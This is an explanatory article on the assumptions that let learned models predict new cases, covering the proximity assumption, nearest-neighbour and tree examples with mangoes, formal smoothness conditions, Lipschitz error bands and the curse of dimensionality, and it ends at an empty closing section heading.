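# Smoothness and proximity assumptions in learned models: when interpolation and extrapolation are justified

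## What does a learned model assume when it predicts a new case?

Machine learning derives prediction rules from examples instead of having people write them by hand. A spam filter learns from emails people have already sorted, and a drug toxicity model learns from compounds a laboratory has already tested. These rules are useful for new inputs, but the examples alone do not determine the outputs for those inputs. Predicting them requires an assumption about how inputs and outputs are related beyond the examples. The most common assumption is that similar inputs have similar outputs. People rely on it both when they interpolate, predicting among known examples, and when they extrapolate, predicting outside the region the examples cover.

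*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates prediction with a shopper who has tasted some mangoes and wants to tell from a new mango's colour and softness whether it will be good. The target function is the true relation between these two measurements and the quality of the fruit. The training set consists of the measurements and verdicts for the mangoes already tasted. A model is any rule that gives a verdict for every combination of colour and softness, and a learning algorithm produces a model from a training set. If colour and softness each run from 0 to 1, every mango is a point in a square, and a model marks off the part of the square where it predicts the mangoes are good. Many different models fit the tasted mangoes perfectly but disagree about the rest.

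Two mangoes with identical measurements may taste different. In that case, the target function is the average outcome for the given measurements. Rafalab's *Conditional Expectations and Smoothing*, a chapter of an online data science textbook, defines it this way.

### Why examples alone do not settle a prediction

The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = x + sin(πx) agree at every whole number, because the sine term is zero there, but at x = 0.5 f gives 0.5 and g gives 1.5. Measurements taken only at whole numbers, however many, therefore give no reason to prefer either function. Further measurements at 0.5, 1.5 and so on could rule out g, but x + sin(2πx) would still fit, and it differs from f by 1 at x = 0.25. For any finite set of measurements, there are functions that fit all of them but differ elsewhere, both inside and outside the measured range. *Language processing in humans and computers*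 (2024) asks what one can learn about functions in general from a finite list of input-output pairs, answers "Generally nothing", and then turns to continuous functions as the learnable ones.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove by counting that observations alone don't favor any output for an unseen input. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and someone has seen the output for m of the inputs. Then k^(n−m) functions fit the observations, and for any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of them give each possible output. In their example, there are 19 inputs and 19 outputs, arithmetic is modulo 19, and the observations are that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and about 15 quintillion of them give any particular value at 0. Both f(x) = x, which most people would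 guess, and the cubic x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fit the observations, but at 0 the first gives 0 and the second gives 9.

Family size alone gives no reason to prefer the line to the cubic. Cubics form a large, flexible family that can fit almost anything, but only 361 of them share this one's two leading terms, which is exactly the number of straight lines.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience with earlier problems cannot show which functions to expect, because those problems are just another finite set of examples, to which the same count applies. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution, in which each creature is born with a fixed function and survives a day only if its function gives the right output for that day's input. If the first generation contains all functions in equal shares, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

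The argument gives every function equal weight, but few people believe that all functions are equally likely in nature. Ebtekar and colleagues treat it as an empirical fact that animals and machines often learn well. Still, the count shows that any preference among the functions that fit the data has to come from outside the data, and that a preference that helps on some problems will hurt on others.

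Such a preference is usually called an inductive bias. In *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (1995), Gordon and desJardins start from Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as any basis for choosing between generalizations "other than strict consistency with the instances". A bias can exclude options, as when an algorithm considers only straight lines, or rank them, as when it allows every curve but prefers gentle ones. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls the ranking kind a soft inductive bias, and argues that it lets a model class stay flexible without overfitting, which means reproducing chance features of a particular sample. For the pair above, allowing only polynomials removes g, while preferring small slopes keeps g but ranks it below f.

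### The proximity assumption

Most shoppers would assume without thinking that a mango much like one that tasted good will probably taste good too. Sapir (2025), in *Practical machine learning is learning on small samples*, states this bias for learning in general, saying that any two observations with "similar" features (the measured inputs) likely have "similar" feedback (the output to predict). Sapir argues that practical machine learning depends on this proximity assumption, and that statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of the field, misdescribes the practice. On Sapir's reading, the theory justifies a method by what would happen if the training set grew forever, whereas a real project has a limited number of patients or bank clients to learn from. The proximity assumption explains why we can expect a small sample to be informative.

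The charge against the theory is too strong, because the central bounds that Sterkenburg and colleagues set out hold for training sets of a finite, stated size. But the bounds require someone to choose a suitable class of models beforehand, and that choice depends on informal judgement about the problem. Sapir's positive claim is compatible with this, since some assumption about the target function is needed and closeness is a natural candidate.

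To support the claim, Sapir rewrites nearest neighbours, local averaging, decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and linear support vector machines in one scheme. Each case has "counterparts", cases that ought to resemble it, and learning means choosing the model with the least total disagreement between cases and their counterparts. A linear support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary, and its training criterion penalizes large coefficients. Sapir reads this as a penalty on how steeply the model's output changes, which ranks smoother models higher.

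The scheme is permissive because each method defines "counterpart" in its own way. Even plain minimization of training error qualifies, with each observation paired only with the model's own output at the same input. So Sapir has shown that all these methods can be described in terms of closeness, but not that closeness explains their success. For the simplest methods the connection is direct, as a small calculation shows.

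### Three simple learners and four mangoes

Suppose the shopper ignores colour and scores taste from 0 to 10. The training set is four mangoes with softness 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and taste scores 3, 6, 8 and 2. The new mango has softness 0.46.

The nearest-neighbour method finds the k training examples closest to the new input and averages their outputs. With k = 1, it copies the score of the mango at 0.5, which is 0.04 away, and predicts 8. With k = 2, it also includes the mango at 0.4, which is 0.06 away, and predicts 7. A common variant weights each neighbour's output by the inverse of its distance, which gives (6/0.06 + 8/0.04) / (1/0.06 + 1/0.04) = 7.2. The accuracy guarantees for such methods in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) require the target function to satisfy a smoothness condition.

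Local averaging fixes the distance instead of the number of neighbours. With a window of 0.1 on either side, it averages the mangoes at 0.4 and 0.5 and predicts 7. If the window is wide enough to include all four mangoes, the prediction is 4.75 for any softness. Rafalab demonstrates the method on polls from the 2008 contest between Barack Obama and John McCain. If public opinion hardly moves within a week, all polls within 3.5 days of a given date measure nearly the same thing, and averaging them cancels part of the polling error. A wider window would cancel more of the error, but opinion is more likely to have changed over the longer period. The chapter therefore fits a short straight line in each window instead of a constant. This assumes only that opinion moved at a steady rate within the window, so the window can grow to three weeks.

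A decision tree cuts the inputs into boxes and predicts the average output within each box. It places each cut where it most reduces the squared differences between outputs in the same box. For the four mangoes, the first cut falls between 0.5 and 0.9, say at 0.7, and the second between 0.2 and 0.4, say at 0.3. The new mango shares the middle box with those at 0.4 and 0.5, so the tree predicts 7. Here "near" means "in the same box", and the tree has partly learned what counts as near, because the scores helped to place the cuts. The prediction jumps at each cut, so a mango at 0.69 gets 7 and one at 0.71 gets 2. According to a course page from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, a tree cannot produce a smooth function. This is compatible with the proximity assumption, which concerns the target function, and a tree's predictions can still approximate a gradually changing target if the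 jumps are small.

The table adds two more mangoes, one in the wide gap between 0.5 and 0.9 and one slightly softer than any the shopper has tasted.

| Method | Softness 0.46 | Softness 0.75 | Softness 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, k = 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Two nearest, equal weights | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Two nearest, inverse-distance weights | 7.2 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Average within 0.1 | 7 | no examples | 2 |
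| Decision tree with two cuts | 7 | 2 | 2 |

At 0.46 the methods' predictions are within one point of each other. At 0.75 they range from 2 to 5, and the window average has no mangoes to average. At 0.92 only the equal-weighted pair differs from the rest, because it gives a mango 0.42 away the same weight as one 0.02 away. Agreement between the methods is weak evidence that they are right, since they all use the same assumption. If taste dipped sharply between 0.4 and 0.5, they would all be wrong at 0.46.

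### Three meanings of "interpolation"

In much recent work on neural networks, "interpolate" means to fit every training example exactly. Sterkenburg and colleagues use the word this way in "benign interpolation", the observation that deep learning methods can fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. The nearest-neighbour method with k = 1 interpolates in this sense, because each tasted mango is its own nearest neighbour. With k = 2 it does not, because it gives the mango at 0.4 a score of 7 when the shopper gave it 6. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, treats exact fit as the strict version of the task and also describes a flexible version, which accepts a looser fit to get a simpler or smoother function and suits noisy data. Whether a model fits its training set exactly has no bearing on where a new input lies.

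In Ord's own definition, a prediction is an interpolation if the new input lies in the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest convex region that contains them all. For softness alone, the hull is the range from 0.2 to 0.9, and with colour added it is a polygon in the square. Ord divides predictions outside the hull into extrapolation and hyperpolation. If all the tasted mangoes had the same colour, a prediction for a mango of that colour softer than any tasted would be an extrapolation, while a prediction for a mango of another colour would be a hyperpolation, because that mango would lie off the line that contains the data. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) also defines interpolation by the hull and warns readers not to confuse it with zero training error, as does an appendix to *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive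 Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021). Balestriero and colleagues find that new inputs described by more than about a hundred numbers almost never fall inside the hull, which limits its use for separating interpolation from extrapolation.

The third usage is local. *sklearn.neighbors.KNeighborsRegressor*, the reference page for the nearest-neighbour method in the Python library scikit-learn, says the method predicts "by local interpolation" of the neighbours' outputs. This usage depends on whether there are examples close by, and the hull is a poor guide to that. The mango at 0.75 lies inside the hull but 0.15 from the nearest example, while the one at 0.92 lies outside it but only 0.02 away. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda, 2020) likewise says that a model may do better just outside the hull, near known examples,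 than inside it where examples are sparse, though points outside the hull are still harder in most practical situations.

From here on, "interpolation" without a qualifier means local interpolation, which is predicting for an input that lies among the training examples and has some of them nearby. The terms "exact fit" and "position inside the hull" refer to the other meanings. The border between interpolation and extrapolation is not sharp, because whether the gap around 0.75 counts as covered depends on how quickly taste changes with softness.

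### What the assumption needs before it gives an answer

The assumption that similar inputs have similar outputs produces a number only when someone supplies a metric, a limit on how much outputs can change with distance, and examples near enough for that limit to be informative. A metric is a rule that assigns a distance to every pair of inputs. Subtraction was enough to measure distance when softness was the only input. With colour added, someone has to decide whether a difference of 0.1 in colour matters as much as 0.1 in softness, and that decision can change which mango is nearest.

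Suppose that taste never changes by more than 3 points for each 0.1 of softness. Given the mangoes already tasted, the score at a softness of 0.46 must then be between 6.8 and 7.8. At 0.75, it could be anywhere from 0.5 to 6.5. At 0.92, which is outside the hull, it could range only from 1.4 to 2.6.

That limit cannot be determined from the four mangoes. The score rose by 2 points between 0.4 and 0.5, so the limit must be at least 2 points per 0.1, but the score could change much faster somewhere between any two of the mangoes. In the example of f and g, if the output can change by at most twice the change in the input, the measurements at 0 and 1 restrict the value at 0.5 to between 0 and 1, which rules out g. Without such a limit, g remains as good a candidate as f.

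Knowing the form of the relation is a different kind of justification. The LessWrong post *alignment as function fitting*, which argues that data alone justify neither interpolation nor extrapolation, gives the example of a metal spring. Within its elastic range, a spring obeys Hooke's law, so its extension is proportional to the force on it. Someone who knows this needs measurements only to find the spring's stiffness, and can then predict its extension under a force far from any they tried. A good straight-line fit without the law would not support the same prediction, because many curves look straight over a short range. But the law holds only within the elastic range, and measurements well inside that range do not show where it ends.

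## What does smoothness formally require?

The shopper's limit of 3 points of taste per 0.1 of softness is one of several conditions called smoothness. In the table below, t is the distance between two inputs and Δ is the size of the difference between their outputs. On a closed interval, such as 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, a function that meets any condition in the table also meets all those above it.

| Condition | What it requires | Meets it | Fails it |
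|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | At each input, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that Δ ≤ ε whenever t ≤ δ | 1/x for 0 < x ≤ 1 | 0 up to x = 0.5, then 1 |
| Uniform continuity | Δ ≤ ω(t) for all pairs of inputs, where ω(t) shrinks to 0 with t | 1/(1 − ln x), with value 0 at x = 0 | 1/x for 0 < x ≤ 1 |
| Hölder continuity | Δ ≤ C·t^β for all pairs, with 0 < β ≤ 1 | √x, with C = 1 and β = 1/2 | 1/(1 − ln x) |
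| Lipschitz continuity | Δ ≤ L·t for all pairs | The distance from x to 0.5, with L = 1 | √x |
| Bounded second derivative | f″ exists and stays between −M and M | 0 for x ≤ 0, e^(−1/x) for x > 0 | The distance from x to 0.5 |
| Analyticity | Near every point, f equals its Taylor series there | e^x | 0 for x ≤ 0, e^(−1/x) for x > 0 |

Continuity lets the permitted step δ vary from place to place. For 1/x, moving the input by 0.01 changes the output by about 0.01 near x = 1, but by 50 between x = 0.01 and x = 0.02. Uniform continuity requires one δ for each output tolerance that works across the whole domain. The modulus of continuity, ω(t), is the largest output difference Δ between any two inputs at most t apart. For x² between 0 and 1, ω(t) = 2t − t², so outputs at inputs 0.1 apart never differ by more than 0.19. For the step function, ω(t) is 1 however small t is.

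Hölder and Lipschitz continuity each give the modulus a specific form. Inputs to √x, a Hölder function, must be within 0.0001 of each other to guarantee that the outputs differ by at most 0.01, whereas a Lipschitz function with L = 1 allows a distance of 0.01. Where a function has a derivative, L is its steepest slope, but Beliakov (2026), in *Fitting scattered data with optional monotonicity constraints on GPU*, points out that the Lipschitz condition does not require a derivative. For example, |x − 0.5| is Lipschitz even though it has a corner, and therefore no derivative, at x = 0.5.

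A bound on the second derivative limits how fast the slope can change, which rules out corners. Analyticity is stricter. The last function in the table has derivatives of every order, but it is zero for all x ≤ 0, and its values there give no sign that it will rise. An analytic function cannot behave this way because its values on any interval determine it everywhere, though a finite set of measurements is not enough to determine it.

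### Why continuity alone gives no error bound

Knowing that a function is continuous and fits a finite set of examples does not restrict its value at a new input. Whatever value we choose there, joining that point and the examples with straight lines gives a continuous function that passes through all of them.

Choosing a condition further down the table does not by itself limit a function's values between data points. The earlier example x + sin(πx) is analytic, and so is x + A·sin(πx) for any A, so the value at 0.5, which is 0.5 + A, can be any number. A numerical limit excludes most of these functions. For example, if the slope may not exceed 2, A can be at most 1/π, or about 0.32.

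On a closed and bounded set, every continuous function is uniformly continuous. *Exponentially improved efficient machine learning for quantum many-body states with provable guarantees* (2023) uses this fact to get one permitted distance for all inputs. But that distance still depends on the function, and it shrinks towards zero along the sequence sin(πx), sin(2πx), sin(3πx) and so on. Someone who does not know which function they face needs one distance that works for every candidate. A class of functions with this property is called equicontinuous. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) informally explains equicontinuity as a Lipschitz constant that all the functions share. A shared Hölder bound would also be enough.

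Even infinitely many examples may not be enough to estimate a function's other values to a chosen accuracy. *Rationally presented metric spaces and complexity* (2025) describes a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose values are easy to compute on a dense set, meaning one with points arbitrarily close to every input. But the function has no computable modulus of continuity, so someone who wants its value elsewhere to within a given error, such as 0.01, cannot compute how near a known point has to be.

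### The Lipschitz band

Suppose the target function has a Lipschitz constant of at most L and the measured outputs are exact. An example with input x_i and output y_i then confines f(x) to the range from y_i − L·d(x, x_i) to y_i + L·d(x, x_i), where d is the distance. Every example imposes such a range, and f(x) has to lie in all of them:

max over i of [y_i − L·d(x, x_i)] ≤ f(x) ≤ min over i of [y_i + L·d(x, x_i)]

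Suppose f(0) = 1, f(1) = 2 and f has Lipschitz constant L = 3. At x = 0.5, the example at 0 limits f(x) to [−0.5, 2.5] and the example at 1 limits it to [0.5, 3.5], so the band of values consistent with both is [0.5, 2.5]. At x = 2, the limits are [−5, 7] from the example at 0 and [−1, 5] from the example at 1. The second interval lies inside the first, so the band is [−1, 5] and the example at 0 does not narrow it.

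*Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026), a survey of recovering functions from samples, shows that the edges of the band are the smallest and largest Lipschitz functions through the data. Every value between them is possible, so narrowing the band requires a further assumption. The safest guess is the midpoint, which is off by at most half the band's width.

In the example, the midpoint stays at 1 until x = 1/3, rises to 2 at x = 2/3, and stays at 2 after that. A larger L makes the flat parts longer and the rise steeper, so the midpoint approaches the prediction of the nearest-neighbour method with k = 1. At x = 2 the midpoint is 2, while a straight line through the two examples would reach 3. Both values lie inside the band, but a Lipschitz limit alone does not justify continuing a trend.

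Half the band's width is at most L times the distance to the nearest example. At x = 2, both equal 3. At x = 0.5, the product is 1.5 but half the width is only 1, because rising from f(0) = 1 to f(1) = 2 uses part of the permitted change. If f(1) were 4, the function would have to rise at the maximum slope L from x = 0 to x = 1, and the band at x = 0.5 would shrink to the single value 2.5.

Examples are least informative when their outputs are all equal. If every measured output is 0, two functions that fit are L times the distance to the nearest example and the negative of that. No method can distinguish them from the data, so its error on one of them is at least L times the distance. Krieg and Ullrich call such a function a fooling function. So before the outputs are known, the smallest error that a method can guarantee over a whole domain is L times the largest distance from any input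 to its nearest example.

These bounds hold only if L is large enough. With L = 0.5, one example above would allow values from 0.75 to 1.25 at x = 0.5, and the other would allow 1.75 to 2.25. These ranges do not overlap, so no function with that constant fits the data. But, as with the mangoes, a value of L that fits the data can still be too small. An L that is too large is safe but makes the band wider than necessary. If the measurements can be off by up to e, each range has to grow by e at both ends. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) studies predictions from data with bounded noise. Its guarantee that these predictions approach the target as examples fill the domain requires the assumed L to be at least as large as the true one.

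### What a bounded second derivative adds

Suppose a straight line joins two neighbouring examples at a and b, a distance h apart. At any x between them, the target f differs from the line by f″(z)·(x − a)(x − b)/2, where z is some point in the interval. The magnitude of (x − a)(x − b) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals h²/4, so the error is at most h² max|f″|/8.

Suppose f(0) = 1, f(1) = 2, and the second derivative never exceeds 2 in absolute value. The straight line through these points gives 1.5 at x = 0.5 with an error of at most 0.25, so f(0.5) lies between 1.25 and 1.75, a range a quarter as wide as the Lipschitz band. The same error formula holds outside the interval. At x = 2, the line gives 3 with an error of at most 2. The possible values are centred on the extended line, so a limit on curvature gives some reason to follow a trend.

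The straight-line bound's advantage over the Lipschitz limit grows as the samples get closer together. The first and second derivatives of sin x are at most 1 in size. With samples 0.1 apart, the Lipschitz limit guarantees an error of at most 0.05, and the straight-line bound guarantees 0.00125. Taking ten times as many samples, 0.01 apart, cuts the first bound by a factor of 10, to 0.005, and the second by a factor of 100, to 0.0000125. Krieg and Ullrich give the general rule for functions on an interval: if the derivatives up to order s are bounded, the best worst-case error from n samples shrinks in proportion to n^(−s).

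A stronger assumption is also easier to violate. The function f(x) = |x − 0.5| equals 0.5 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so a straight line between those points predicts 0.5 at x = 0.5, where the true value is 0. No bound on the second derivative applies, because the function has a corner at x = 0.5. The Lipschitz band with L = 1 runs from 0 to 1 at that point and contains the true value.

### Smoothness on average

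A Lipschitz constant has to be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere in the domain, even if inputs hardly ever occur there. Krieg and Ullrich defend this strictness on the grounds that the class of functions represents everything the single unknown target could be, so a guarantee has to hold for the whole class. They admit that the right class is hard to determine in many applications.

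Hanneke, Kontorovich and Kornowski (2023), in *Near-optimal learning with average Hölder smoothness*, define the slope of a function f at an input x as the largest value of |f(x) − f(z)|/d(x, z)^β over all other inputs z. The Hölder constant is the largest slope at any input. They replace it with average smoothness, which is the mean slope over inputs drawn from the data distribution.

For the step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, the slope at x is 1 divided by the distance to the jump raised to the power β, so it grows without limit near the jump. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean slope is only about 2.8 when β = 1/2, but it is infinite when β = 1, the Lipschitz case. If inputs never fall between 0.4 and 0.6 and are spread evenly over the rest of the range, the mean for β = 1 is about 4.0. The same function therefore counts as rough or smooth depending on where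 its inputs fall. Hanneke and colleagues use this step function to show that the gap between the average and worst-case measures can be infinite.

They also prove that average smoothness is enough for learning. For noise-free outputs in d dimensions, the average error from n examples shrinks roughly like n^(−β/(d+β)), compared with n^(−β/d) for functions that are smooth everywhere. For a Lipschitz-type condition, these rates are 1/√n and 1/n in one dimension, but nearly equal in ten. The average version can still give the better bound, because each rate is multiplied by a factor that grows with its own smoothness constant, and the average constant may be far smaller. For noisy outputs, Hanneke and colleagues have a method that works in principle but takes too much computation. *Efficient Agnostic Learning with Average Smoothness* (2023) addresses this problem.

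These guarantees apply to the average error over many inputs. They don't give an error band for a particular input, which may be the one beside the jump. An average guarantee is acceptable for someone sorting a million parcels, but less so for a doctor who needs a prediction about one unusual patient.

*A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes* (2025) uses a related quantity for class labels, probabilistic Lipschitzness, which measures how far a labelling rule is from satisfying a Lipschitz condition with a given constant. Its learning method benefits when the rule is nearly Lipschitz and does not require knowing the constant in advance.

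### Smoothness where data are dense

In semi-supervised learning, most examples have no labels. A hospital, for instance, may have thousands of scans, only some of which an expert has examined. *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006) uses the unlabelled inputs to find where data are common, and weakens the proximity assumption so that close inputs must have close outputs only in regions of high density. If a chain of closely spaced inputs connects two distant ones through such a region, their outputs should also be similar. Inputs on either side of a sparse region may have quite different outputs.

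For classification, this becomes the cluster assumption that inputs in the same cluster probably belong to the same class. Equivalently, the boundary between classes runs through regions with little data. The chapter's example is telling a handwritten 0 from a handwritten 1. A shape on the boundary might be a very elongated zero, which people seldom write.

Tan and Zang (2026), in *High-dimensional Semi-supervised Classification via the Fermat Distance*, make the assumption precise. Let η(x) be the probability that an input x has label 1 rather than 0. Within every cluster, |2η(x) − 1| must exceed a fixed positive number, which keeps η away from 1/2. They illustrate this with two classes on a sphere, one concentrated around each pole. With the concentration they choose, the clusters are the caps beyond 30 degrees north and south. At the edge of the northern cap, an input belongs to the northern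 class with probability about 0.993. At the equator the probability is 1/2, so the assumption would fail if a cluster reached that far.

Mey and Loog, in a survey of the field, describe the assumption as very strong because, when it holds, it allows exponentially fast learning. Tan and Zang prove an exponential rate for errors within clusters, under further conditions that include a Lipschitz limit on η. Outside the clusters, by an earlier result they cite, unlabelled data cannot reduce the error, so the assumption does not help with a new input in a sparse region, however many unlabelled examples are available.

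### Labels that jump

A label that is either 0 or 1 cannot change gradually, so Murali, Rojas and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions*, do not assume a smooth label. They assume that η is Lipschitz if the classes overlap, and that any two inputs with different labels are at least a distance γ apart if the classes do not overlap.

The gap assumption is a form of Lipschitz condition. Between inputs with different labels, the output changes by 1 over a distance of at least γ, so the label is Lipschitz with L = 1/γ on the inputs that actually occur. The function's behaviour inside the gap does not matter, because no inputs fall there. The two error bounds in the paper therefore have the same form. The method averages the labels of examples within a distance λ of the new input, and the error from using neighbours instead of the input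 itself is at most Lλ under the Lipschitz assumption and λ/γ under the gap assumption. With γ = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the second bound is 0.25.

If a new input is less than γ from a labelled example, it must have the same label, because the assumed gap requires inputs with different labels to be at least γ apart. If no labelled example is that close, the gap alone does not determine the label. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning in a procedure that outputs a label only when every model consistent with the Lipschitz limits and the known labels predicts that label, and otherwise abstains.

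In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart images from different classes are in real datasets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, the closest training images with different labels were 0.212 apart. In SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, they were 0.094 apart after the removal of three of the 73,257 examples, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. Distances from test images to training images of other classes were similar. More images could still shrink these gaps, so the measurements do not establish a gap for all possible images.

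Many cases lie between a clean gap and heavy overlap. A common way to describe them is to limit how often inputs are ambiguous. The probability that η(x) is within ε of 1/2 must be less than C·ε^β for some C and β. *K-NN active learning under local smoothness assumption* (2020) calls this condition margin noise. If inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and η(x) = x, the probability is 2ε, so the condition holds with β = 1 and any C above 2. As β grows, ambiguous inputs become rarer, and in the limit η jumps across 1/2.

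### Smooth targets, smooth models and smooth probabilities

The band and the straight-line bound depend on the smoothness of the target function, which can be quite different from the smoothness of a model fitted to the data. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) fits the same eight points with a polynomial of degree seven and with a chain of straight segments. Both curves pass through every point, but the polynomial is much steeper in places. The data are the same, so this difference comes entirely from the choice of method.

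A model can also be smoother than its target. A constant function, for example, has a Lipschitz constant of 0 but can be wrong almost everywhere. *Geometrically Constrained Learning II* (2026) gives an algorithm whose output is Lipschitz with a chosen constant, even if no Lipschitz function produced the labels. The guarantee then compares the model's error with that of the best Lipschitz function, which may fit poorly.

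The bound on a model's error at a new input depends on the Lipschitz constants of both the target, L_f, and the model, L_m. Suppose the nearest example is a distance d away and the model's error there is e. Over that distance, the target can change by at most L_f·d and the model by at most L_m·d, so the error at the new input is at most e + (L_f + L_m)·d. With e = 0, d = 0.05 and both constants equal to 3, the bound is 0.3. If only L_m is known, there is no bound, because the target could change by any amount between the two points.

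A model sometimes has to be steep to fit its training data. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) notes that if two training examples of different classes are very close together, any classifier without training errors has a large Lipschitz constant near them. Other models are steeper than the data require. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) observes that a neural network trained to keep its boundary out of dense regions can still change abruptly near the data, and therefore adds a separate penalty on changes within a small distance of each example.

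A smooth target also does not guarantee that training finds an accurate model. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small neural networks whose outputs consist of straight pieces and compared their errors with two benchmarks. The first was the straight-line bound for pieces of equal length. The second was half that bound, which is the best such pieces can do if they need not pass through the samples. For x² between 0 and 1, for example, a line through both endpoints is off by 0.25 in the middle, and lowering it by 0.125 halves the largest error. All 24 networks had errors larger than the second benchmark, by factors of 1.3 to 14.9, and 23 had errors larger than the first.

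When labels are 0 or 1, the average outcome for an input x is η(x), the probability that its label is 1, so η is the target function in the sense used for the mangoes. Even if η is smooth, two nearly identical inputs will have different labels about half the time in a region where η is close to 1/2. The rule that makes the fewest errors predicts 1 wherever η exceeds 1/2, so its prediction jumps at the boundary even though η does not. A Lipschitz limit on η therefore supports an estimate of how likely a label is, but the label itself is predictable only where η is close to 0 or 1.

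## How close must the training data be, and how many examples does that take?

The shopper's Lipschitz limit is 3 points of taste per 0.1 of softness, so to guarantee an error of at most 1.5 points, every possible mango must be within 0.05 of an example. For softness alone, ten mangoes at 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95 are enough. If colour matters too, and the distance between two mangoes is the larger of their differences in softness and colour, the shopper needs a 10 by 10 grid, or 100 mangoes. With ten measurements per mango, the grid needs 10 billion mangoes.

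The covering number of a set of inputs is the smallest number of points needed to put every input within ε of at least one of them. With the distance just described, each example covers a cube of side 2ε and volume (2ε)^d, so covering a unit cube in d dimensions takes at least (1/(2ε))^d examples. Other common distances change the constant, but the number still grows like (1/ε)^d as ε shrinks. This exponential growth with dimension is called the curse of dimensionality. For example, halving ε doubles the number of examples in one dimension and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten dimensions.

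Real examples seldom fall on a grid. If the mangoes are picked at random, it takes about 519 on average to get at least one in each of the 100 grid cells, and even then the nearest example may be up to 0.1 away.

Smoother target functions need fewer examples, but higher dimensions still require more. If a function has bounded derivatives up to order s, the worst-case error with n examples shrinks as n^(−s) on an interval and as n^(−s/d) in d dimensions. In ten dimensions, if the second derivatives are bounded, halving the error takes 32 times as many examples. A ten-dimensional function would need bounded derivatives up to order ten to match the one-dimensional Lipschitz rate.

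### The cost of a small average error

A guarantee for every input may be more than someone needs. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, give the standard formula for the average squared error of local averaging with n noisy examples and a window of width σ:

expected error = C₁/(nσ^d) + C₂σ⁴

The first term is the noise left after averaging the roughly nσ^d examples in a window. The second comes from the target's curvature, which makes the average over a window differ from the value at its centre by an amount proportional to σ², or σ⁴ when squared. A wider window reduces the first term and increases the second. The error is smallest when the width is proportional to n^(−1/(4+d)), and it then shrinks like n^(−4/(4+d)).

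With n examples, the error shrinks as n^(−4/5) in one dimension and as n^(−4/14) in ten. Setting the errors equal shows that matching the accuracy of n₁ examples in one dimension takes about n₁^((4+d)/5) examples in d dimensions. Matching 100 examples in one dimension therefore takes 100^2.8, or about 400,000, in ten.

| Dimensions | Grid points for ε = 0.05 | Examples for local averaging to match 100 in one dimension | Increase in examples that halves the averaging error |
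|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 2.4 times |
| 2 | 100 | 250 | 2.8 times |
| 5 | 100,000 | 4,000 | 4.8 times |
| 10 | 10^10 | 400,000 | 11 times |
| 20 | 10^20 | 4 × 10^9 | 64 times |
| 100 | 10^100 | 4 × 10^41 | 67 million times |

The third column gives only orders of magnitude, because it assumes that C₁ and C₂ are the same in every dimension. Nearest-neighbour classification has a similar problem, because the part of its error that more data can remove shrinks roughly like n^(−2/d), as Bengio and colleagues report.

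### Data near a surface of few dimensions

A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. If the photographs filled the whole 3,072-dimensional space, then by the rates above no feasible training set would be large enough. Yet models learn to classify them from 50,000 examples. One possible explanation is the manifold hypothesis, which holds that the data lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*). The manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it.

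When a fixed camera photographs a mug on a turntable under constant lighting, the turntable's angle determines all of the thousands of pixels in each photograph. The possible photographs therefore form a closed curve in pixel space, with intrinsic dimension 1. The number of photographs needed to have one within distance ε of every point on the curve grows only like 1/ε.

A nearest-neighbour method benefits from this without being given the manifold. It uses only the distances between close neighbours, and Bengio and colleagues point out that over short ranges these approach the distances along the surface. The examples must be dense enough for that to hold, because on a surface rolled like a carpet, two points on adjacent layers can be close in the surrounding space but far apart along the surface. A strongly curved manifold also needs more examples, because methods that approximate it with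 flat patches need more patches, each with at least d + 1 examples.

*Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) tests how intrinsic dimension affects diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. The models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 synthetic images of three kinds of subject, with an intrinsic dimension of either 10 or 100. Errors were consistently lower at dimension 10, and the gap widened slightly as the training sets grew, as the theory predicts. The widening is better evidence for the theory than the lower errors alone, which could mean that simpler images are easier to generate.

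### How many dimensions do real data have?

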